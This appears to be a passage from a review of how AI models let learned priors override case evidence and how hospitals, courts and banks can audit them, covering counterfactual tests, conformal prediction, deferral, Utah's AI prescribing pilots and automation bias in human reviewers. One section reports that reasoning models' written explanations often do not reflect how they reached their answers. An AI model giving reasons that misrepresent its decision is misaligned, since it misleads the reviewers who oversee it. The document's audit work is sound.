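*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studied how models use labels that rate sources as high or low in reliability. The researchers swapped the labels and left the evidence unchanged. When a source's rating fell, models became less confident and asked for more evidence, as the researchers intended. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on fact-checking raised this share from 10.5% to 15% for the 8-billion-parameter model in the main test, although the reward did not include the labels.

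The researchers then trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the swapped labels, keeping the correct verdict the same. This training cut the changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings for the 4-billion-parameter model. It had no detectable effect on the larger model.

Su and colleagues' view that only the content of the evidence should decide the verdict is debatable, because evidence from an unreliable source has a smaller likelihood ratio. Most of the changed verdicts switched to or from "not enough information", which can be sensible when every source loses its good rating. In one example, a higher rating for a single source moved the verdict from wrong to right. A switch from "supported" to "refuted" is harder to defend when all the ratings fall together. Training a model to keep its verdict regardless of the ratings protects it against false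 ratings but also makes it ignore accurate ones.

Asking a model to judge the reliability of its documents has helped little so far. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that a model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when it rated the trustworthiness of its documents before answering.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from training. Its test shows a model several worked examples of a false scientific rule, then asks a question that the real rule answers differently. Among responses that matched either answer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Existing ways of training models to learn from examples made smaller models easier to mislead, by up to 15 points.

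Li and colleagues instead trained models on pairs of prompts that asked the same question. The examples followed a rule that applied in one prompt and a private or unadopted rule in the other. Averaged over four models, this training raised scores on ordinary learning from examples by about 6 points and on resistance to false rules by about 9. However, the prompts contained clues that a forged document would leave out, such as wording that presented the rule as a personal theory.

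The training pairs also don't teach a model to accept a genuine correction, which is what matters most when a law or guideline changes. Both prompts in a pair have the same correct answer, usually the one the model already knows. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends giving models both verified updates and plausible false updates to the same question. That would show whether a model has learned when to change its answer or has only become easier to persuade.

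Developers can use past outcomes, where available, to decide how far to trust a prior. In Zhang, Sagan and colleagues' *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026), a language model rates how relevant each variable is to a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay. The method trains many statistical models that rely on these ratings to different degrees, some not at all, and combines them according to how well they predict cases left out of their training. Under certain assumptions, Zhang and colleagues proved that the combined model does no worse than the best such combination, apart from statistical error, so bad ratings can do only limited harm. A bank with thousands of repayment records could use this method. It would be less useful for a rare combination like anencephaly and anticoagulants, because the guarantee concerns average error and past records would contain almost no such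 cases.

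## Which tests would show that a model ignored the evidence?

No training method described so far reliably prevents a model's priors from overriding new evidence, so a hospital, court or bank has to test the model it plans to use. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because atypical cases are rare, and a model can score well while failing most of them. A better audit starts before anyone relies on the model, by changing the evidence in test cases to see whether its answers change. It then looks for warning signs while people use the model and keeps checking its decisions afterwards.

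### Before use: change the evidence

An institution should start with paired counterfactual tests built from the kinds of cases it handles. A court could present the loan guarantee dispute twice, once with every event before 2021 and once with every event after it. A bank could present a company report with and without the sale of the company's most profitable division. The share of pairs in which the model gets both answers right is a better measure than the bias trap rate, which doesn't count cases where the model switches to a different wrong answer. Experts should also answer the altered version without seeing the intended answer, to confirm that the edit changed the correct answer.

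A model may also switch answers because of the order in which the prompt lists them. To check for this, *CDEG* (2026), a paper on diagnostic agents, presents two candidate diagnoses in both orders, before and after the evidence is edited. It keeps a case only if both orders favour one diagnosis before the edit and the other after it. An auditor who does the same can be more confident that the evidence caused the change.

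Removal tests show whether a piece of evidence affects the answer, but removing one item at a time can miss many invalid effects. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) split each of 500 computer-generated cases into eight findings and gave five open models every combination of them. Medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects and found 11 invalid. In one, a patient's lack of recent travel made a model favour Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Removing single findings would have caught none of the 11, and testing pairs as well would have caught 4. All 11 came from an analysis of up to three findings together, so the study doesn't show that three is enough.

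Deleting a finding also differs from reversing it. If an auditor deletes "no chest pain" from a record, the record no longer shows whether the patient has chest pain. To test whether the model responds to chest pain, the auditor has to change the record to state that the patient has it.

With images, the edit itself may influence the answer. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, erased polyps, tumours and other findings from medical images with software that fills the gap with plausible tissue. He then asked nine models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, whether the finding was present. They reported 41% to 62% of the erased findings. For comparison, he made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the finding intact. The score is the difference between the two conditions:

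evidence sensitivity gap = share of "absent" or "refer" answers after erasing the finding − share of those answers after the comparison edit

A model that always answers "present" or always refers the patient to a doctor scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

Some of the reported findings may not have been mistakes. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, called a finding present in 55% of their readings of erased images, so the software may have left signs of disease behind. The study's strongest evidence that the models relied on the question comes from colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings best supported the erasures and the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

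A good score on such a test doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. A small model that Gurram trained on edited images reported only 10% of the erased findings and scored 0.76. But it found none of 48 collapsed lungs in images from an outside collection, because the first stage of its training included only four images of the condition. After he retrained it with more patients who had the condition, it found 53 of 100. A hospital therefore needs test cases for every condition it will ask a model about, including ordinary ones.

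### When a changed answer is still wrong

A swap test, which replaces the evidence with evidence for the opposite answer, can show that a model responds to its input. In the chest X-ray study, the models that used the image kept about half of their correct answers after the swap. But a model that changes its answer every time isn't necessarily reliable, because it may accept anything it reads.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took 203 questions about whether a treatment worked better than an alternative, each with reports of clinical trials. They replaced the treatment in both the question and the reports with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Without the reports, the nine models tested were more likely to answer "uncertain". With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported,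 even when the treatment had become mustard gas or a bowling ball. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, replacing the real treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

The models' answers are defensible if the question is only what the reports say, but a doctor would question why a drug trial included a bowling ball. An audit that gives credit for any answer that follows the evidence would score these models highly, so it should also include documents that a competent professional would reject.

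### What the model already expects

The last test before use is a recall probe, which asks for the answer without the case evidence, as the financial recall test did with share prices. If a model often answers correctly from a name and a date alone, the test cases may be in its training data, and the auditor should replace them with newer ones. As in the Kodak example, remembering an outcome doesn't mean the model uses the memory when it has the evidence, so a recall probe can't replace the paired and swap tests.

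A model that follows a patient over several days may also rely too heavily on its own earlier estimate. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers used 4,580 records from patients and had a model assess each patient's need for mechanical ventilation. Across five conditions, they changed only the risk estimate that the prompt attributed to the model's previous assessment, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from that number. An earlier estimate could reasonably influence the answer if it reflected information missing from the current record, but here the researchers had chosen the number themselves.

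### Warning signs during use

Once a model is in use, nobody knows the right answer when it responds, so staff need indirect signs of trouble. One sign is that the model gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Consistent answers are much less informative, because each run uses the same weights and so the same learned prior. A model that strongly associates blood thinners with bleeding may order the head scan every time. On mARC, even the best models in the first study were overconfident when researchers measured confidence by how often a model's answers agreed.

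Software can also compare new cases with past ones and flag unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a new scanner. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested such detectors on eight supply-chain tasks with data from before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. The detectors signalled a change in all eight, but the loss of reliability ranged from under 1 percentage point to over 70. The size of the signal gave almost no indication of the size of the loss. A hospital should treat an alarm as a reason to retest the model on recent cases.

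These detectors are poorly suited to catching prior override, because an atypical case looks familiar. The chart of the patient with anencephaly resembles thousands of charts of drowsy patients on anticoagulants, apart from one line, so a detector that compares whole records would probably not flag it.

### Deferral

Utah's Department of Commerce has published results on deferral to physicians from a pilot of Doctronic's AI system, which renews existing prescriptions. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and the rest too cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%.

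Together, these figures suggest that the system referred roughly three quarters of the cases physicians wanted to look into. In every 100 requests, it referred about 19 that physicians thought needed a person, and recommended renewal in about 6 others where they wanted more information. Wanting a laboratory result doesn't mean a renewal would have harmed anyone, and the system's recommendation may have influenced the physicians. Even so, this share is more useful than the 91% agreement rate, which doesn't cover the referred cases.

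A model that refers twice as many patients will make fewer false claims even if it is no better at telling difficult cases from easy ones. Gurram screened 270 rules for deciding when a model should answer or refer. The rules that improved the results did so by making the model more cautious overall, and none made it better at telling erased findings from intact ones. He also proved that no such rule can separate the two groups better than the signals it works from. If the model's probabilities are the same for a typical and an atypical patient, a rule based on those probabilities can't refer only the atypical one.

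### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital wants a rate of 90%. It takes 99 past cases with known diagnoses, called calibration cases, and gives each a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis

The hospital ranks the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 10% for a lung clot, the set is pneumonia and heart failure. The hospital might let the model proceed when the set contains one diagnosis and refer the patient to a doctor otherwise.

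If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the set includes the right diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though an inaccurate model will produce larger sets. The assumption that old and new cases are interchangeable is called exchangeability. It fails if the new cases are of a different kind, and their scores may then mostly fall in the last ten places.

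Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all patients, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be much lower in some groups. If 2% of patients are atypical, the sets could miss the right diagnosis for every one of them and still reach 90% overall by including it for 92% of the rest. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found a similar imbalance in skin images, where the sets met the overall target but included the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma.

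One solution is to calculate a separate cutoff for each group. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a proof that the guarantee then holds within each group, provided that group's old and new cases are exchangeable. This is difficult for rare groups because a 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases per group. If 2% of patients are atypical, finding nine takes about 450 patients. With only nine, the cutoff is the highest score among them, so the sets may be too large to be useful.

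### When the guarantee fails

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, applied conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each patient, to five conventional models that detect chronic kidney disease. The sets included the right answer for 80% to 98% of patients from the same source as the calibration cases, against a target of 90%, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients from a hospital in another country. This test was deliberately harsh, since the second hospital's data lacked seven of the 24 inputs and 24% of its patients had the disease, compared with 63% in the first group.

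The sets also gave little warning. One model produced a single diagnosis for each of the 97 patients and was right for 24% of them. In two of the five models, the share of patients whose set did not contain exactly one answer rose from 3%, to 20% in one and 53% in the other. In the remaining three it fell or rose by only 1 percentage point, so a hospital watching for a rise in referrals would have noticed nothing. Watching this rate worked much better on computer-network data in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, where it rose sharply in all twelve trials. A rise in referrals is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate doesn't show that the model is still reliable.

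Conformal prediction can still be useful on new data. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* describes a classifier that misclassified 129 of 789 lymphoma samples from a new source, 112 of which the conformal method flagged for expert review. The benefit depends on how many correct classifications it also flagged, since experts have to review those too. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, prediction sets for pancreatic cancer samples from a new source included the right answer about 85% of the time against a target of 95%, a much smaller shortfall than in the kidney study.

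A change in a language model's settings can weaken the guarantee even if the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models under 12 configurations in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They varied settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing. Testing with the calibration settings could substantially overstate how often the sets would include the right answer under other settings. A bank should therefore recalibrate whenever its supplier changes the configuration.

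*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to calibration cases whose prompts resemble the new one. The weighting improved coverage when a model moved between subjects in a set of exam questions. It would probably do little for the anencephaly case, because the most similar prompts would describe ordinary patients on anticoagulants.

### Why a good explanation is weak evidence

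A model's written reasons may not show whether it used the evidence. A model can mention the decisive detail and still give the wrong diagnosis, as GPT-5 often did on MedEinst. The written reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, including 1,082 legal ones. It inserted a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The reasoning counted as faithful if it passed two checks. The first required that, both with and without the insertion, the reasoning and the answer agreed or the model explained any change of position. The second required that the insertion changed either the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. About half of the outputs (49.7%) failed, mostly on the first check.

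The figure probably overstates the problem, because a model fails the second check even if it notices the planted flaw, explains it and keeps its original answer. Failures were less common in law than in mathematics and programming. But Han and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for model and task, so a model that usually gives the right answer may still give reasons that did not produce it.

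Asking a model to rate its evidence has a similar weakness. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that models' internal numbers contained information about the strength of medical evidence, but the grades they gave when asked did not. A better check is to change the evidence the model cites in its explanation. If a model says it diagnosed a lung clot because of the patient's past clot, the reviewer can remove the past clot from the record and ask again.

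### Why random review misses the problem

After release, institutions usually check a random sample of decisions. Suppose 2% of cases are atypical, and the model gets half of these wrong and 3% of the rest:

overall error = 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 3.9%

If 2% of cases are atypical, and a model gets half of those wrong but only 3% of ordinary cases wrong, its overall error rate is about 3.9%. A model that gets 3% of both kinds wrong has an error rate of 3%. Telling these two rates apart reliably takes a random sample of roughly 2,800 cases. A random sample of 100 contains two atypical cases on average, but about 13% of such samples contain none (0.98^100), and about 37% contain no atypical case that the first model gets wrong (0.99^100).

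The remedy is to sample atypical cases on purpose.

| Cases reviewed | Atypical cases expected | Chance of seeing at least one error on an atypical case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 1 | 39% |
| 100 at random | 2 | 63% |
| 500 at random | 10 | 99% |
| 10 chosen because they are atypical | 10 | 99.9% |

Ten chosen cases are also enough to tell the two models apart. A model with a 50% error rate on such cases will make at least two errors in 99% of samples, while one with a 3% error rate will do so in only about 3% of samples. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the reviewer has to weight each group by its real share of cases.

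It is hard to know which cases are atypical. Some are easy to list in advance, such as patients with a contraindication, disputes that began before a law changed, and companies that have just sold a division, and software can search records for these. AI can help find less obvious ones. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes a tool at University of Utah Health that searched a young patient's long record and found that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Doctors then treated the patient for a dangerous heart rhythm problem. A smaller random sample is still necessary, because no list will include every kind of atypical case.

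### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. The app analyses photographs of the patient's face and a medical questionnaire. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then, up to the 500th patient, reviews prescriptions after the app has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) instead describes the last stage as a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

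*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the conditions for moving to the next stage. The app's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the app must never miss a "hard stop", a case it should send to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

A model with the error rates in the example above would meet the first condition on average, because it would be right 96.1% of the time. The second condition is stricter. If every atypical case were a hard stop, the model would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without missing one, but only about a 2% chance of doing so for the next 400, so the second stage would very probably expose the flaw. By then, though, the app would have sent about four wrong prescriptions to pharmacies.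 Nolla's chief executive argues that the likely side effects are mild, such as redness and peeling, which is a fair reason to start with acne.

The pilot would be less likely to expose a rarer flaw. If 0.2% of patients were atypical and the app got half of them wrong, there would be a 61% chance that the first 500 patients included no such error. Random checks in the last stage would add little, because with 500 new patients a month, a 10% sample would contain an atypical case about once every ten months.

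Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the reasons the pilot's app must not prescribe. A patient might answer "no" to a question about immune problems and then list a drug that suppresses the immune system. Reviewers could check every prescription issued to patients whose answers conflict in this way. They could also submit two test cases with the same photographs, only one of which lists the drug. According to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, the app is supposed to refer patients when it is not confident, but that would not help if it confidently overlooked the drug.

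In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If 2% were atypical, there would be about 200 such cases, enough to measure the error rate on them well. But the company would have to report that rate separately, since an average over all the cases would hide it.

In Utah's earlier renewal pilot, physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can act alone, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Rarely prescribed classes therefore get as much initial review as common ones. After that, physicians check about 10% of renewals at random. The 250-renewal rule doesn't ensure similar coverage of atypical patients within a class.

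States are running such pilots while federal regulation stalls, as Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told her that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work. Neither of the conditions that Holland & Knight describe for Nolla requires a paired counterfactual test. Utah has set up a network of outside evaluators, who could run such a test before the pilot moves to its next stage.

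## Can a human reviewer catch the error?

The physicians who approve the Utah app's first acne prescriptions can stop only the errors they notice. People who review a machine's advice are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow the advice even when other information shows it is wrong. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A doctor makes the first kind of error by approving the head scan for the patient with anencephaly, and a loan officer makes the second by overlooking the sale of a company's best division because the model didn't mention it.

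### Why the error looks right

When a model favors its priors over new evidence, it usually gives the answer the reviewer would have expected. Doctors learned the link between anticoagulants and bleeding from much the same literature as the model, so a recommendation for a head scan raises no suspicion. Physicians got about a third of the mARC questions wrong even without AI advice. A reviewer who misses the same detail as the model will agree with it, and may take the agreement as confirmation.

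Reviewers become less watchful when a machine has a good track record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Deferring to the model can even be sensible on average. The model in the earlier example is wrong in 3.9% of all cases but in half of the atypical ones. Suppose a reviewer working alone is wrong in 10% of all cases and 20% of atypical ones, and that the two make their mistakes independently. When only one of them is right, it is the model 73% of the time, so a reviewer who always defers will be right more often than one who never does. In atypical cases, however, the reviewer is the one who is right 80% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs to know when a case is atypical, and can't tell this from a familiar answer.

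### Physicians and a false classification

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would abandon a wrong classification when patients' outcomes contradicted it. After excluding those who failed attention checks, their two experiments included 223 physicians recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug of unproven effect. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

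The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Experiment 1: drug works (105 physicians) | Experiment 2: drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
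|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effect on "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effect on "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The labels affected the evidence physicians saw as well as their ratings. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three untreated for comparison. Ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered, so many physicians may simply have rated how often treated patients got better. That would explain why a useless drug seemed to work, but not why the two labels received different ratings.

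The physicians who believed the labels made a smaller mistake than it seems. The average physician in the first experiment treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In samples that small, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 28 points between recovery rates, and the ratings for the two labels differed by only about 20. A physician who assumed somebody had validated the AI could reasonably have kept some trust in it. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring may have been sensible for their participants, who knew nothing about the disease and were not told whether the system was experimental.

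The physicians' belief in the useless drug is harder to defend. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. With groups of that size, chance could have hidden a true effect of about 23 points, but the two ratings averaged 57. The physicians may not have read the scale as a difference between recovery rates, though 0 was marked as completely ineffective. The AI may not have caused this mistake, because no group worked without labels and people often overrate treatments for illnesses that usually clear up on their own.

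The participants were also self-reported doctors, although Prolific screens for profession and the researchers asked again. They had no histories or examinations to consult and no expectations about an invented disease. In a real case of prior override, the reviewer's own knowledge supports the wrong answer, so the experiments may understate how hard the error is to catch.

Whether physicians liked AI made no detectable difference to how often they gave the drug in the first experiment, but other evidence suggests that attitudes matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Those who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer errors, and people also corrected fewer when a correction took extra effort.

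### Trials with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

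If all the loss came from the three altered cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. The effect on physicians who read a wrong answer may be larger, because only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial had no group without AI and no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the training helped.

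*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which experience gave partial protection. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong that often, so these figures are better evidence of how people respond to an error than of how many errors would get through.

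Wrong advice also gets through in working clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the model's responses, 115 in all. Evaluators judged that clinicians had fully adopted 25 of these, partly adopted 42 and not acted on 48. Some clinicians might have chosen the same treatment without the model.

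In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists reviewed 115 cases with an AI's help, and on 19 slides both the pathologist and the AI got the diagnosis wrong. All 19 errors came from six atypical cases, which included poor-quality slides and an invasive cancer beneath a normal-looking surface. In four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when they worked without the AI.

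Reviewers may check AI output more after catching fabrications in it. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verify citations. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Prior override rarely prompts this extra checking, because reviewers may never discover that a genuine citation supports an outdated rule.

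The model's confidence doesn't help the reviewer much. John and colleagues also put 60 contract cases to three AI services. Meta AI rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and in 19 cases it was wrong with a confidence of at least 9. John and colleagues attribute such errors to the models giving old judgments more weight than a 2018 amendment. But only ten cases tested the amended law, and Meta AI got half of those right, so at least 14 of the 19 errors came from ordinary contract law.

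### Reviewers who reject good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024) reports 359 cases in skin cancer diagnosis where the AI was right and disagreed with the physician. The physician still ended up wrong in 170 of them when shown only the AI's answer, and in 160 when shown an explanation too.

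Ignored advice may also explain why access to a strong model sometimes helps so little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work in which the benefits seemed larger when physicians had training or the model fitted into their workflow.

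*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI suggestions raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong suggestions barely lowered their accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign of resilience, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Members of the public started at 70% on an easier task and lost 15 to 21 points when the AI was wrong. Their loss was largest when a language model explained the wrong answer.

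The clearest gains from AI come from an experiment in legal review. A court gives a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined debt cases in Los Angeles, where court attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The court had approved all 92 cases in one sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed such cases against seven legal requirements. Some students also saw a model's assessment of each requirement, with quotations from the file.

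Students with the model were 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and 26% faster than unaided students. They caught 17 of 18 mismatches between the complaint and the amount requested, while unaided students caught 11. They also caught 9 of the 11 most serious defects, compared with 8 for unaided students. They corrected most of the model's mistakes but followed a few that unaided students had avoided. The model made these errors on its own, so the trial is a fairer guide to the net effect of advice than one with errors planted in half the cases. However, the students had ten minutes per case and a printed checklist, which court staff don't have.

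A model can help doctors avoid many errors while causing a few new ones. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With DeepSeek-R1's help, they made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) were right without the model and wrong with it. These were mostly borderline cases, so an average improvement can hide new harm to patients whose cases are borderline.

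### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the model's answer can't anchor on it, that is, start from it and adjust too little. Judges and jurors also anchor in experiments, according to *Man and machine* (2026). Xu and colleagues had some participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and others see it first. When a language model explained the suggestion, seeing it first raised by 19 percentage points the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is a difference of about four people. The order had no detectable effect on the physicians' final accuracy.

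People may also become stubborn once they have made a judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found pathologists reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right. The rate of automation bias was only about 7%. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, but pathologists in a hurry seemed to follow wrong output more closely when they did follow it.

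Having reviewers write down a diagnosis before they see the model's helps catch errors caused by learned priors only if the reviewer would notice the decisive detail alone. A doctor who misses that detail, reads "anticoagulants, drowsy" and writes down "possible bleed" will find that the model agrees. Asking reviewers to first list the findings that don't fit the obvious diagnosis would probably help more than asking only for their diagnosis.

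### Showing the detail that counts against the answer

Worledge and colleagues' system showed each quotation beside the verdict it supported, so students could check the source quickly. But quotations chosen to support an answer won't reveal that the model's prior overrode the evidence. A model that recommends the head scan can quote the medication list accurately and leave out the anencephaly.

A better display would show the finding that most weakens the recommendation. Software could look for that finding with removal tests, or by using a separate model to generate arguments for a different answer. The display should appear for every important decision. Xu and colleagues suggest revealing conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, but in prior override the two are likely to agree, so the warning would probably not appear. Showing a contrary finding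 every time could also lead reviewers to reject good advice, so a trial should count both bad recommendations accepted and good ones rejected.

### A second reader

Suppose each of two reviewers misses an error half the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 25% of the time, but if the same familiar pattern misleads both, they both miss it closer to 50% of the time. The pathologists' shared errors fell on only six cases, which suggests that a second reader who sees the same model answer would often get the same cases wrong. A second reader should work without seeing the model's answer or the first reader's.

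Reviewers can also use other models as a second check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and rating for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

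This method suits planted errors because the other models are unlikely to share them, but prior override comes from associations that many models learned from similar text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all often repeated their original diagnosis on MedEinst, so a panel of such models might show a green light for the error the physician needs to catch.

### Reviewing only the deferred cases

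Having people review only the cases the model defers saves the most time, but it relies entirely on the model's uncertainty to select those cases. It would have helped with the six difficult pathology cases, because the AI had low confidence in all of them. It fails when the model is confident and wrong, because no one reviews the case.

An institution that uses this design therefore still needs the targeted checks of atypical cases described earlier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, and requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. Most workplaces require an explanation only from reviewers who override the system, which makes agreeing easier. But written reasons take time, and a court attorney with four minutes for a case file of about 55 pages can't write many.

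### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though these duties do not apply yet. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (roughly the developer) must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, decide to disregard it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act doesn't require overseers to resist the bias or to catch any particular share of errors.

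Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while many of its causes, such as workload and training, lie with deployers. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notice to users. Enforcement is also difficult, because the right answer is often unknown and a single bad decision doesn't prove that someone was biased.

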